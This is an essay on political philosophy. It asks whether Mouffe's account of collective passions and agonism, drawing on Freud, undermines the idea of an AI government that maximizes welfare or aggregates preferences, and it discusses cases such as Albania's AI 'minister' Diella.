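# Political Passions, Group Identity and the Limits of AI Government That Maximizes Welfare

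## The theory and the kind of AI government in question

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict between groups is a permanent feature of politics, and that a healthy democracy gives this conflict a legitimate form instead of trying to end it. She opposes theories that explain politics by individual interests or the search for rational agreement because, in her view, they leave out the shared passions that bind people into a "we" set against a "they". Her argument bears on an old hope, revived by artificial intelligence, that a machine could govern better than politicians by working out which policies leave people best off and putting them into effect. No state has such a government. Albania has an AI "minister", but officials still make the decisions.

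### Mouffe's view of politics

Mouffe made her name with *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which she wrote with the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau. They use "hegemony" to mean the way one arrangement of power comes to look like the natural order. They hold that no social order has a final foundation. Each one took shape through struggle and shut out other possibilities, so people who want a different order can always challenge it. Mouffe carried this idea into democratic theory in three later books. *The Return of the Political* came out in 1993, *The Democratic Paradox* followed in 2000, and *On the Political* appeared in 2005. She summarizes the resulting theory in her essay *Democratic Politics and Conflict*.

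The essay distinguishes "the political" from "politics". "The political" is the dimension of antagonism that Mouffe finds in all human societies. It can appear in any social relation, whether religious, ethnic or economic, and nothing can eradicate it. "Politics" is the collection of practices, discourses and institutions with which people try to establish order and live together while that potential for conflict remains. On this view, a country could change its politics almost without limit, even replacing its parliament with a board of experts or a computer, and the political would remain.

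Antagonism is a relation between enemies who deny each other's legitimacy. Mouffe does not think every we–they relation is antagonistic, since two groups may remain merely different for generations. The relation becomes antagonistic when one group starts to see the other as a threat to its identity or existence. Her alternative is agonism, a relation between adversaries who share an allegiance to "liberty and equality for all" but disagree, sometimes fiercely, about what those words require. Each wants its interpretation to prevail but accepts the other's right to fight for the opposite one. For Mouffe, the aim of democratic politics is to turn potential antagonism into agonism.

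Mouffe distinguishes adversaries from competitors. In the liberal picture, as she describes it, parties compete for office on neutral ground, and whoever wins leaves existing power relations much as they were. Her adversaries have rival projects for the whole order of society. No argument can reconcile these projects, and one of them has to lose. The contest holds together because both sides accept the democratic procedures under which it takes place. Mouffe therefore asks for some consensus on democracy's institutions and basic values, but she expects people to go on disagreeing about what those values mean.

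She therefore criticizes the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, who argued in the 1990s that the adversarial model of politics had become obsolete, and the centre-left and centre-right parties that came to offer voters much the same programme. She distrusts phrases like "good governance", which she thinks present a choice between alternatives as a matter of competent management. She describes the resulting mood with a motto from the protest movements that followed the financial crisis, "We have a vote, but we do not have a voice". If voters cannot find real alternatives among democratic parties, she expects their passions to come back in more dangerous forms.

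### One dispute in three vocabularies

Mouffe sorts the theories of democracy that she rejects into two models. In the aggregative model, democracy is a way of combining individuals' interests or preferences. In the deliberative model, whose best-known defender is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, it is a search for decisions that everyone could accept through reasoned discussion. Mouffe argues that defenders of both models wrongly expect a rational procedure to produce a consensus and overlook the part that passions play in forming collective identities.

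Suppose a government proposes to close the last coal mine in a region that has depended on mining for a century. On the aggregative model, the miners have an interest in their wages, the neighbours in cleaner air, and households elsewhere in the price of electricity. A vote or a cost-benefit calculation combines these interests into one decision, and compensation can reduce the losses of those the decision harms.

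The deliberative model asks the same people to give reasons that the others could accept. A miner who wants to keep his job has to explain why it would be unfair for one region to bear the losses from a policy that benefits everybody, and the neighbours have to explain why their health should come first. If the discussion goes well, it might end in a closure spread over ten years, with new work in the region, and even those who wanted something else could see why.

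Mouffe would start instead from the identity "we miners", which the plan to close the mine sets against a "they" made up of ministers and city dwellers. In her view, the two sides disagree over who gets to say what equality means while a country rebuilds its economy. Neither money nor discussion settles this, since one project or the other will shape the region. Democracy should let the two camps fight through parties with clearly different programmes, so that if the miners lose this year, they remain citizens with every right to win the next election.

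An aggregative theorist can reply that attachment to the mine is one more thing people value, so the calculation should include it along with the wages and the air. Much of the case for an AI government depends on whether that answer works.

### What a welfare-optimizing AI government would be

A welfare-optimizing AI government is a hypothetical AI system with the authority to choose public policy. It would maximize either measured welfare or aggregated preferences, and these two goals would produce rather different systems.

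The first maximizes measured welfare, meaning well-being as recorded by indicators such as income, health or reported life satisfaction. One unit it could use is the "WELLBY" (well-being-adjusted life year), which appears in the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. British officials use the unit to help compare projects, and ministers then decide. In the hypothetical government, the AI system would instead choose whichever policy was expected to produce the most WELLBYs.

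Suppose, to use invented figures, that closing the coal mine lowers the life satisfaction of 2,000 miners by one point for three years, a loss of 6,000 units. It also raises the life satisfaction of 100,000 neighbours by a tenth of a point over the same three years, a gain of 30,000 units. The net gain is 24,000 units, so the system closes the mine.

The second machine works by preference aggregation, which is any rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. It would collect these preferences from votes, surveys or perhaps people's behaviour, and then apply the rule. If the rule is a simple majority and 55 percent of the country would rather keep the mine open, it stays open, even though many of them want this out of sympathy with the miners and would gain nothing themselves. The two machines give opposite orders on the same facts because people often want things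 that would not raise anyone's score on a satisfaction survey.

The preference version is roughly the aggregative model run by a computer. The welfare version departs further from democracy as any of these theorists understand it, since it needs only people's answers to a question about how satisfied they are with their lives, and not their opinions about the mine. An objection to one version may therefore not apply to the other. For example, a citizen's complaint that nobody asked her opinion is much stronger against the welfare version than against a system that polls her every week.

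Both versions differ from the AI that governments use today, which advises officials or runs services. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether a human has the last word and whether the system chooses the aims of policy or only applies aims that others have set. Public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, offers many examples of this more limited AI. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) describes a Brazilian system called Alice that looks for signs of fraud in tenders, and a Portuguese one that helps the Court of Auditors with checks it lacks the staff to do. It also cites a 2025 OECD survey in which 54 percent of the AI models in procurement supported planning before the tender and 31 percent supported the tender itself.

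AI of this kind can do serious harm. Brojka notes that public bodies in the Netherlands and other EU countries used AI to screen people's eligibility for social aid, found that the results were discriminatory and later withdrew the systems. But a legislature had decided that the aid should exist and who deserved it, and the software applied that policy badly. Such cases provide a good deal of evidence about automated administration but only a little about a machine with authority over the policy itself.

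In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) accepts that people might hand their government to an AI. He argues that it would be a poor substitute for democratic government, and that better data and faster computers would not change this. Algorithms solve problems that somebody has already defined. Political questions tend to be those where the aims are disputed and where it is still unclear what to do after the experts have given their advice and all the data have been collected. Somebody then has to decide, and in a democracy the decision's legitimacy comes more from popular authorization than from its quality.

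Part of Innerarity's case is out of date. He contrasts human judgment with "if… then" decision trees and binary categories, and he cites a child who can recognize a cat after two pictures while a machine needs an enormous number. Current language models handle context and ambiguous questions too well for that contrast to be very convincing. His point about disputed aims still holds, because it does not depend on how capable the machine is. Someone has to decide that policy should maximize life satisfaction before a system can be built to do it, and people who think the state exists to defend a faith, a nation or a class will not agree with that decision.

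In Mouffe's terms, such a settlement is hegemonic. She developed her theory against liberal philosophers and centrist parties, and none of the four books in which she built it is about AI government. Applying it to AI government extends her argument, and the extension could fail even if she is right about parties and parliaments.

### How far practice has gone

Attempts to put AI into political office go back to at least 2017, and most have been for publicity. Kayser-Bril lists several in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Researchers in New Zealand presented a chatbot named SAM that was supposed to offer both "true representation" of people's wishes and "better policy for everyone", combining the two versions of the welfare-optimizing government. The project went quiet within months. A British candidate who promised to use opinion-gathering software to become a "superhuman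 Member of Parliament" won 99 votes out of 36,000. In March 2023 the Romanian government introduced Ion, an "AI councilor" meant to analyse and summarize what Romanians wanted. The prime minister's live dialogue with Ion later turned out to be staged, and by early 2025 its website no longer responded.

Albania's Diella is the best-known case and the one closest to real power. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services. According to Fortune (2025), it helped users access about a million digital inquiries and documents there. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

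In law, Diella is a project of Rama's and holds no office. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the president's decree approving the new cabinet did not list Diella. Article 2 of the decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The Albanian constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, and the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no constitutional basis. The president's office also described Article 2 as giving a function to the prime minister when it answered journalists' questions in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*.

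On September 18, 2025, the government played a video in parliament in which the avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, declared itself "constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session broke up after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The opposition already disputed the legitimacy of that May's elections and would probably have protested against Rama's programme with or without an avatar, so the protest is weak evidence of a revolt against rule by machine.

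Accounts conflict on what Diella decides. In January 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) described it as a system dedicated, among other things, to deciding who receives public tenders. Rama contradicted this at the launch of a platform for start-ups, saying, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" (Euronews Albania, *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*). Rama has reasons to play down the role after first talking it up, but the other evidence supports him on this point. In October 2025, DW found no sign that Diella had a true decision-making role. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as yet to come and noted that the government had not fully explained how it would be done.

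The same article reported that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, in an investigation into rigged tenders. The suspect contracts did not include Diella's development, and the investigation was still open. People still run the software, and according to Verfassungsblog, the prime minister's office and executive agencies supervise it, while no parliamentary committee oversees it.

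By late 2026 Diella had expanded as a service. At the end of October Rama presented new functions on e-Albania, with up to 19 services and identification by the user's eyes, according to 24 Orë's *Rama prezanton risitë e Diellës në e-Albania*. On November 17 the government launched a new model of centralized procurement. In the public broadcaster's report, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Kalemi (2026) still gave Diella the title of minister.

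The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account of that launch, gives more detail about the plan. Diella is to assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. It is also to supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Rama said that Diella "is being prepared" for this work and that construction of the new electronic system was about to start. According to the account, humans will still make the decisions. Even if officials came to approve every evaluation the system produced, they would be delegating only the choice of a supplier. Politicians would still decide whether Albania should build a road or a hospital, and for whom.

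## Mouffe's argument about passions and collective identity

Mouffe's objection to rational models of politics depends on her view that a kind of shared feeling holds a political group together. She calls this feeling passion and distinguishes it from emotion.

### Passions and emotions

In *The affects of democracy*, a lecture she gave in Sofia in 2018, Mouffe explains why she speaks of "passions" rather than "emotions". She argues that emotions usually belong to individuals, whereas politics always deals with collective identities. Passions can belong to individuals too, but she prefers the word for its "more violent connotations", which suggest a confrontation between groups. By passions she means the common affects that politics mobilizes in forming a "we" and a "they". An affect is, roughly, a feeling that moves people to want something and act on it.

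Suppose each of the 2,000 miners in the earlier example lies awake worrying about his mortgage. Those are 2,000 separate emotions, and they may have no political effect. If the miners then march through the capital behind their union's banner, angry at the ministers who "want to finish us off", their anger is about what is being done to "us". A miner without a mortgage can share it, and so can a retired miner who loses nothing when the pit closes. Mouffe calls this kind of anger a passion.

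Mouffe settled on this vocabulary gradually. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she wrote of the role of "passions and emotions" in securing allegiance to democratic values. Her 2022 book *Towards a Green Democratic Revolution* has almost the same phrase, which Phipps (2023) quotes in *Popular passions and the left*, but with "affects" in place of "emotions". The change rules out reading her as calling for a warmer politics with more feeling in the speeches, which the older wording allowed. On her definition, a government that sent every citizen a sympathetic message suited to their mood would address emotions but not passions.

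Mouffe does not want to drive reason out of politics either. In *Le politique et la dynamique des passions* (2003), she calls for rethinking its place and complains that democratic parties appeal only for reason and moderation while their rivals speak to people's desires and fantasies.

### How people come to share a feeling

Mouffe denies that groups have a fixed essence. She argues that people acquire political identities, such as worker or patriot, through identification, the process by which a person takes a group, leader or cause as part of who they are. She therefore has to explain how many strangers come to identify with the same thing, and she bases her explanation on Freud, Spinoza and Wittgenstein.

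Mouffe takes from Sigmund Freud the idea that libido, the energy of the instincts, binds the members of a group together. People feel this energy as various affects, and it can flow in many directions. She concludes that no class or nation has inherent feelings. She would not expect workers to be naturally socialist or the unemployed to be naturally resentful of foreigners.

Mouffe draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza to explain what causes people to desire and act as they do. Spinoza distinguished an affection (*affectio*), the state of a body when another body acts on it, from an affect (*affectus*). He held that every being strives to go on existing, and he called this striving *conatus*. When something outside acts on a person, the striving takes the form of a particular affect, which moves the person to desire one thing rather than another and to act accordingly.

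Mouffe draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn to speak and think by taking part in "language games", activities that combine words and actions. She extends this to politics, arguing that people acquire their political beliefs and desires from the practices they join. In her view, their allegiance to democracy is closer to what Wittgenstein called "a passionate commitment to a system of reference" than to the conclusion of an argument. Even a voting procedure works only among people who already agree, in practice, on much about how to use it.

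In Mouffe's account, practices produce affects in people, the affects give rise to desires, and the desires lead to action. In the mining town, the practices might be union meetings, the brass band, the annual gala and the collection for a family whose father is ill. A boy who grows up with them learns to be proud of the pit before anyone gives him a reason to be. If the union closes its hall and the only meeting left in town is one where speakers blame immigrants, the same boy may learn to resent immigrants instead.

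Mouffe's own examples are of this type. The 2022 book, as quoted in a Sublation Magazine review, describes Brexit as a "hegemonic signifier" that "generated strong affects" and so mobilized a wide range of people. According to Phipps, she also argues there that the Covid pandemic left people wanting more protection, which advocates of neoliberalism offer to provide in an authoritarian way. The wish for security is not inherently left-wing or right-wing, and she warns that the left will lose ground if it dismisses that wish as conservative.

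Mouffe's argument is philosophical and can't be used to predict which practices will produce which feelings, or how strong those feelings will be. The rest of her argument could still hold if Freud was wrong about instinctual energy, because it needs little more than the claim that people learn whom to love and whom to resent from the practices they take part in.

### The argument premise by premise

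Mouffe does not number her premises. Put in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. Political actors are collective. Individuals vote and march, but they do so as members of parties, classes, nations or movements, and a theory of politics has to explain how these form.
2. Collective identities need affective investment. People with the same interests become a group only when they care about belonging to it.
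3. Each "we" needs a "they" to mark it off. Nobody can say who belongs without some idea of who does not.
4. The relation between a "we" and a "they" can always become hostile.
5. Models that start from individual interest or from moral reason cannot represent any of this. They begin with a person who calculates or a person who judges impartially, so a group can appear in them only as a number of such persons.
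6. Democracy must therefore give passions an outlet in contests between adversaries.

These claims need different kinds of support. The claim that groups depend on emotional attachment is psychological, and evidence could overturn it. The claim that any we–they relation can turn hostile is about what is possible, so peaceful relations don't refute it. For the same reason, a government can't use it to judge how much to worry about a particular relation. The claim about rival models depends on whether Mouffe reads them fairly, and some of their defenders think she does not. Engelken-Jorge, who takes the deliberative side, argues that her case rests on a misguided concept of reason and excessive pessimism about human nature.

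### The constitutive outside

The premise that every "we" needs a "they" rests on the idea of the "constitutive outside". In the 2003 article, Mouffe credits the term to Henry Staten, who coined it with themes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida in mind. People create an identity by distinguishing it from something else, and what they exclude helps define it. Her examples are pairs such as form and matter, black and white, or men and women. She adds that people often rank one member of such a pair above the other.

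The category "civilian" is a harmless example of this logic. It excludes soldiers but depends on them, because nobody could be a civilian in a country where people had no concept of a soldier. Civilians and soldiers may get along well, which fits Mouffe's view that a we–they relation need not be antagonistic.

Her political example is the consensus that Beck, Giddens and the centrist parties welcomed. On her theory, a consensus that includes everyone should be impossible, because it would be a "we" without a "they". She argues that the centrists found their "they" in "the extreme right", a label they stretched to cover neo-Nazis, the authoritarian right and right-wing populist parties. Such a mixed category explains very little about any of these groups, but in her view it assures "good democrats" that they belong together.

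The second half of the example matters more to Mouffe. Since the centrists had given up the idea of a political adversary, they drew the line in moral terms, between good and evil. Voters can defeat an adversary at one election and face him again at the next, but with an evil enemy there is nothing to debate, and the only aim left is to get rid of him. Mouffe concludes that the people who wanted to leave the friend–enemy model behind ended up reinforcing it.

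This is a shrewd description of how some politicians talked, but it is only one case, chosen by the theorist whose premise it illustrates. Also, even if a word needs a contrast to have meaning, people might be loyal to a group that has no rival. Psychologists have run experiments to test this.

### Why the argument reaches the aggregative model

Mouffe devotes more of her 2000 paper to the deliberative model of democracy than to the aggregative one, but her argument applies to both. The aggregative model is closer to what an AI maximizer would do. Mouffe traces it to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in the 1940s that mass democracy had made the classical idea of popular sovereignty inadequate. He proposed defining democracy as a system in which people accept or reject their leaders in competitive elections. Anthony Downs developed the approach in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*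 (1957). Theorists of this school abandoned the idea of a "common good", believed that self-interest motivates people, and expected stability to come from compromises among interests. They preferred to discourage popular participation in decisions because they thought it would only disrupt the system.

John Rawls, Habermas and their followers found this picture of democracy impoverished and blamed it for citizens' disaffection. Mouffe agrees, but objects that they replaced one kind of rationality with another. Habermas describes an ideal discussion where everyone has an equal chance to speak, question the agenda and challenge the rules. He accepts that real discussions fall short because people never fully set aside their particular interests, but he regards this as a practical obstacle. Mouffe replies that people can understand one another only because they share particular ways of life,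 so removing every particular attachment would make discussion impossible.

Mouffe argues that aggregative and deliberative theorists share a view of the individual. Both place individuals before society, "either as utility maximizing agents or as rational subjects", and consider them apart from the language, culture and power relations in which they live. She draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and declared opponent of liberal democracy, who wrote that liberal thought avoids politics by moving between ethics and economics. She argues that deliberative democrats have turned politics into ethics, while aggregative theorists took their inspiration from economics. She rejects Schmitt's conclusion that liberal democracy is doomed.

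Mouffe holds that politics helps to create people's identities rather than simply representing "the interests of pre-constituted identities", and that people's preferences change with their identities. This complicates any plan to govern by counting preferences.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that 40 percent of the miners tell a survey they would accept a generous payment for the closure. The union then calls a strike. After six weeks of picketing, in which neighbours have brought soup and police have made arrests, only 10 percent say they would take the money. The miners answered honestly both times. If a preference-aggregating system uses the 40 percent, it ignores what the miners now want. If it uses the 10 percent, its decision depends on the kind of political struggle it was supposed to make unnecessary.

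A defender of the system can answer that it should ask people often and use their latest views, including their loyalties. That seems a good answer to the problem of changing minds, but a weaker one to Mouffe's other complaint, that somebody must still decide how much the miners' loyalty counts against harm to the neighbours' lungs. She describes properly political choices as "undecidable from a strictly rational point of view", so for her any fixed rule for weighing the two takes a side. An aggregative theorist will say that every government takes sides in this way, and that publishing the rule at least makes this open. Mouffe could accept this if people who want a different rule have a real chance of winning power and changing it.

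Her 2022 book comes closer to discussing rule by technology than her earlier work did. Anđelković, in *Chantal Mouffe, Towards a Green Democratic Revolution*, describes the book's first chapter as partly about how the pandemic helped establish a digital form of capitalist governance. It did so through "solutionism", roughly the belief that technical fixes can settle social problems, and the aim was "finally dethroning politics". This complaint about governing with digital tools is still some way from an argument about a machine with authority to choose policy, but the objection to the aggregative model easily extends to such a machine.

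### The displacement claim

Mouffe's conclusion that democracy must give passions an outlet also depends on the displacement claim, her prediction that passions denied a democratic outlet return as ethnic, religious or moral hostility. If neglected passions faded instead, a government could safely neglect them.

She had already argued firmly in 2000 that people who cannot identify with any attractive idea of citizenship look for other collective identities, which often endanger the bond between citizens. She called the growth of religious, moral and ethnic fundamentalisms "the direct consequence of the democratic deficit". The 2003 article explains the mechanism in a little more detail. When parties don't offer voters a choice between different policies, citizens group themselves around religion, ethnicity or moral values that they regard as non-negotiable, instead of around policies.

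Identities of this second sort are more dangerous because disputes between them are harder to settle. Two parties that disagree about taxes can compromise or take turns in office, but it is much harder to see what a compromise would look like when the dispute is over who really belongs to the nation. The losers of such a dispute may feel that the rest of the country has told them they should not exist, whereas losing a tax vote only costs people some money.

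As a prediction, though, the claim is loose. Mouffe expects too much consensus to produce "apathy and disaffection" or, in the worse case, an explosion of hostility, so a quiet country and a violent one can both seem to confirm it. The political theorist Mihaela Mihai reports that Mouffe interpreted the riots in the Paris suburbs as a failure of institutions to give angry young people a voice (Mihai (2014), in *Theorising agonistic emotions*). Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, goes further in support of Mouffe by connecting the exclusion of passions with extreme individualism, citing both the financiers behind the global financial crisis and some of the looters in the 2011 London riots. Bankers' bonuses, looting, low turnout and religious fundamentalism are rather too varied to attribute to one cause.

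Mouffe's explanation also competes with an economic one. In the 2018 lecture she blames the success of right-wing populism on the lack of an alternative between parties, but she also describes a steep rise in inequality that had pushed much of the middle class into insecurity. People might turn to nationalist parties because they have become poorer, and would perhaps have done so even if the main parties had offered distinct programmes. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare places with similar economies whose main parties had converged to different degrees. The comparison would count against Mouffe's claim if ethnic and religious hostility grew as fast where the parties were far apart as where they were close together.

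### Whether passions respond to judgment

Mouffe wants democracy to "tame" passions without eliminating them. Mihai, who is sympathetic to the project, asks what passions would have to be like for anyone to tame them. An adversary, in Mouffe's sense, is angry but still respects her opponent's right to disagree, so she must be able to shape, direct and sometimes give up her anger. Mihai concludes that Mouffe's theory implicitly assumes that passions are at least partly open to judgment.

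Mihai recommends a theory of emotion called weak constructivist cognitivism. It is "cognitivist" because it holds that an emotion contains a judgment about the world. Anger at an insult, for example, includes the belief that there was an insult, and a person who learns that she misheard the remark will probably stop being angry. It is "constructivist" because it holds that societies teach their members what to feel, towards whom and how strongly. They teach, for example, that anger at the moon is inappropriate. It is "weak" because it accepts that biology limits what societies can teach, and that people still have feelings their society has taught them not to have.

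On this basis Mihai objects to the word "passion", because it implies that people undergo feelings passively and because philosophers have long used it to belittle feeling. She also thinks that Mouffe places all the responsibility on institutions and parties. Mouffe asks institutions to provide arenas for conflict and parties to offer distinct programmes, but says little about what citizens owe each other. Drawing on the political theorist Cheryl Hall, Mihai adds that citizens should examine the beliefs behind their loyalties and ask whether these are compatible with democracy.

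Mihai's main example is Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech of 1963. King spoke to people who had good reason to be angry, and he did not ask them to calm down. He addressed white Americans as brothers, appealed to an idea of equality already in the constitution, and offered a hope that excluded violence. Mihai calls this indignation "fit for adversaries". The speech was passionate, but it also made a claim about justice that listeners could assess.

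If Mihai is right, the gap between Mouffe and Habermas is considerably smaller. Mouffe says that accepting an adversary's view is more like a conversion than like rational persuasion. But on Mihai's account, citizens can at least sometimes persuade each other by showing that someone's anger rests on a mistake, which a deliberative democrat would recognize as a kind of reason-giving.

Mouffe could reply that passions are malleable, as she says in her account of practices, but that judgment is not what changes them. In the 2018 lecture she cites Spinoza's principle that only an opposed and stronger affect can displace an affect. On her reading, King's hope prevailed over the wish for revenge because churches, marches and songs had made it the stronger feeling, and a correct argument would have changed nothing among people without those practices.

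The speech fits both accounts, so it gives no reason to prefer one. A better test would be a case in which people learn that a belief behind their anger is false while no rival movement is offering them anything else to feel. Imagine that the miners believe the government is closing their pit to save one in the prime minister's home town, and that published accounts then prove otherwise. Mihai would expect some of the hostility to subside, while Mouffe would expect the miners to find another reason for it. Both probably happen, and it would take evidence from real cases to show in what proportions. The proportions matter a good deal for AI government, because a system that explained its decisions clearly might correct mistaken beliefs but has no obvious way to give people a rival cause to join.

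Jones raises a related difficulty by comparing adversaries to two chess players who have opposed styles but accept the same rules. Each must first want to play and accept that he may lose, and in Jones's view Mouffe does not explain what brings enemies to that point. He finds it paradoxical that deeply divided societies have the most to gain from agonism but are the least likely to adopt it. Mouffe admits that some people will stay outside, and in *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* she keeps the category of enemy for those who reject the basic democratic consensus. But naming this group leaves open how many of its members a democracy could persuade to accept the shared rules.

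### Separating discussion from decision

In *Deliberative democracy in divided societies* (2005), the political theorist John Dryzek defends deliberation against both agonism and what he calls "analgesia", the dulling of conflict by keeping it out of public discussion. He thinks deliberation can handle even clashes of identity if it takes place at some distance from state power. He proposes a state in which the groups share power and a lively public debate that is only loosely connected to the state and partly crosses its borders.

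The reasoning is that people listen badly when anything said may hurt their side. In a parliament about to vote on the mine, a miner who admits that the dust makes children ill helps the other side win. In a public forum with no power over the mine, perhaps with visitors from mining regions abroad, he can admit it and still defend his town. What people say there may influence politicians later, but the forum makes no decision, so neither side loses there. Dryzek can thus accept Mouffe's view that identities are real and conflicts bitter, and still hold that deliberation can help people deal with them.

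Mouffe's best answer is already in her 2000 paper, where she argues that a deliberation ends only when somebody makes a decision that excludes other possibilities, and that those who make it should not escape responsibility by appealing to general principles. Separating the debate from the decision moves this exclusion to another institution. The power-sharing government still has to close the mine or keep it open, and one side will lose.

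This answer works well against anyone who promises a consensus without losers, but Dryzek does not need to promise that. He only needs the losing side to have had a hearing and the two groups to hate each other a little less. Mouffe herself allows for compromises, as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". The remaining disagreement is over whether talk without power can satisfy people's passions, and Mouffe has some reason to doubt it. The Spanish protesters she likes to quote complained that they had a vote and no voice, and people whose debates never seem to affect a decision might complain that they are heard but have no power to decide.

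Dryzek's proposal separates public debate from state decisions, but the groups that debate also share power in the state, so each has representatives who help make those decisions. Someone designing an AI government might be drawn to the separation alone, since citizens could debate freely while a welfare-optimizing system decided. That design would leave out the power-sharing, and Dryzek's argument gives no reason to think that debate alone would keep the peace.

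## What Freud and Canetti contribute

Whether free debate could keep the peace under a government that nobody can vote out depends partly on what unites groups and what turns them against each other. *Rethinking of the Significance of Passions in Political Education* (Yamanaka, 2019) traces Mouffe's answer to two works by Freud, *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego* (1921) and *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930). In *On the Political*, Mouffe also uses Elias Canetti's *Crowds and Power* (1960), which describes parliament as a battle in which both sides have given up killing.

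### Freud on what binds a group

Freud started from the observation, already made by others, that people in a group feel more strongly and think less clearly than they do alone. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on crowds, attributed this to suggestion and the prestige of leaders, and others to imitation or contagion. Freud thought these words named the effect without explaining it. He illustrated the problem with an old riddle: if St Christopher carried Christ, and Christ carried the whole world, where did Christopher put his foot? People often notice a feeling in someone else and resist it, so a theory has to explain why they give in to it in a group.

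Freud's own explanation for the ties within a group was libido, the energy of all the instincts that people call love. Sexual love is the core of it, but he included self-love, friendship, love for one's parents and children, and devotion to abstract ideas. In a group these instincts have lost their sexual aim. Freud thought this made the ties last longer, since sexual desire weakens each time it is satisfied.

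Freud also considered whether people with shared interests might tolerate each other for the sake of what they gain from cooperating. He answered that this tolerance would last only as long as the immediate advantage, but added that people who work together usually become attached to each other beyond what is profitable. The aggregative model treats the miners in the earlier example as people who happen to have the same interest in their wages, whereas on Freud's account, years of shared shifts would have made them a group that could survive the loss of those wages.

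Freud's main examples were the Catholic Church and the army. In both, members believe that their leader, Christ or the commander-in-chief, loves them all equally. Each member is tied to the leader and to his fellow members, and Freud thought the second tie depended on the first. He offered panic as evidence. Troops who have stood firm in great danger sometimes run from a smaller one, so the size of the danger cannot be the whole explanation. Freud argued that the soldiers had lost their tie to the commander and, with it, their ties to each other, so that each man suddenly faced the enemy alone. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a soldier who hears that his general is dead also has good reason to expect defeat.

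### Identification and the shared ideal

Freud called identification the earliest emotional tie to another person. In his account, a small boy wants to be like his father, which is different from wanting to have him as an object of love. The boy then notices that his father stands between him and his mother, and his wish to be like his father becomes a wish to replace him. Identification is therefore ambivalent from the start and can produce tenderness or a desire to get rid of someone. According to Yamanaka, Mouffe thinks this process explains how collective identities form and offers a clue to how antagonism begins.

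Identification can also replace a lost love. Freud cites a child who was unhappy about losing a kitten, declared that he was the kitten, and crawled about refusing to eat at the table. But the kind of identification that matters most in groups begins when people notice something they have in common. In Freud's example, a girl at a boarding school gets a letter from someone she is secretly in love with, which makes her jealous, and she has a fit of hysterics. Some of her friends then have fits too. Freud's explanation is that they would have liked a secret love affair themselves, so they put themselves in her place. He thought their sympathy resulted from this identification and didn't cause it.

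Freud needed one more idea, the ego ideal, to extend his account from the boarding school to the army. The ego ideal is the part of the mind that watches and judges the rest, and it develops from the demands that parents and others make on a child. Someone deeply in love may put the beloved in its place. Whatever the beloved does then seems right, because the part of the mind that would have criticized it has stopped working. Freud thought a hypnotist took the same place, and he described hypnosis as a group with two members.

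A group with a leader forms when many people put the same person in the place of their ego ideal. Because they measure themselves against the same ideal, they also identify with each other. Suppose every miner in the region judges his conduct by what the union's founder would have thought of it. Each will then see a miner from another pit as a comrade, even if the two have never met.

Freud accepted that an idea or a common wish might replace the leader. He also suggested that hatred of a particular person or institution could unite people just as love does. If so, a government that nobody loved could still unite its opponents through their shared hatred of it.

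Freud traced the demand for equality within groups to childhood jealousy. An older child is jealous of a new baby and would like to push it aside, but the parents love both, so the child has to give up its hostility and identifies with the baby instead. Its jealousy turns into a demand for equal treatment, so that if it can't be the favourite, nobody else can be either. Freud derived the wish for social justice from this demand. If he was right, a welfare-optimizing AI government that gave more to one town because its residents would gain more from each pound spent might offend people in other towns, who could feel less favoured even when they also became better off. This is an inference from his theory.

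### Love inside the group and aggression outside it

In 1921 Freud noted that neighbouring towns are jealous rivals and that closely related peoples look down on each other. He said the source of this readiness to hate was unknown. By 1930 he had decided that aggression was an instinct in its own right. In Freud's later account, civilization encourages people to identify with each other to restrain this instinct, because the advantages of cooperation would not be enough to hold a society together.

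Freud concluded that love can unite a large number of people as long as others remain outside to receive their aggression. He gave the name "the narcissism of minor differences" to the feuds and mockery between similar neighbours, such as the Spanish and the Portuguese or the English and the Scots. He considered this a relatively harmless way for a community to satisfy its aggression and strengthen its unity. His other examples, which included the medieval massacres of Jews and the Soviet persecution of the bourgeoisie, were far from harmless. He wondered what the Soviets would do once they had no bourgeois left.

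Mouffe accepts much of this. She agrees, Yamanaka reports, that a society can reduce hostility among its members by encouraging bonds of love. But these bonds also determine who does not belong, so enmity remains possible. Yamanaka presents love and aggression as two sides of libido, whereas Freud used that word only for the instincts of love and treated aggression as separate. On his view, more affection within a group does not use up its members' aggression, which still needs an outlet.

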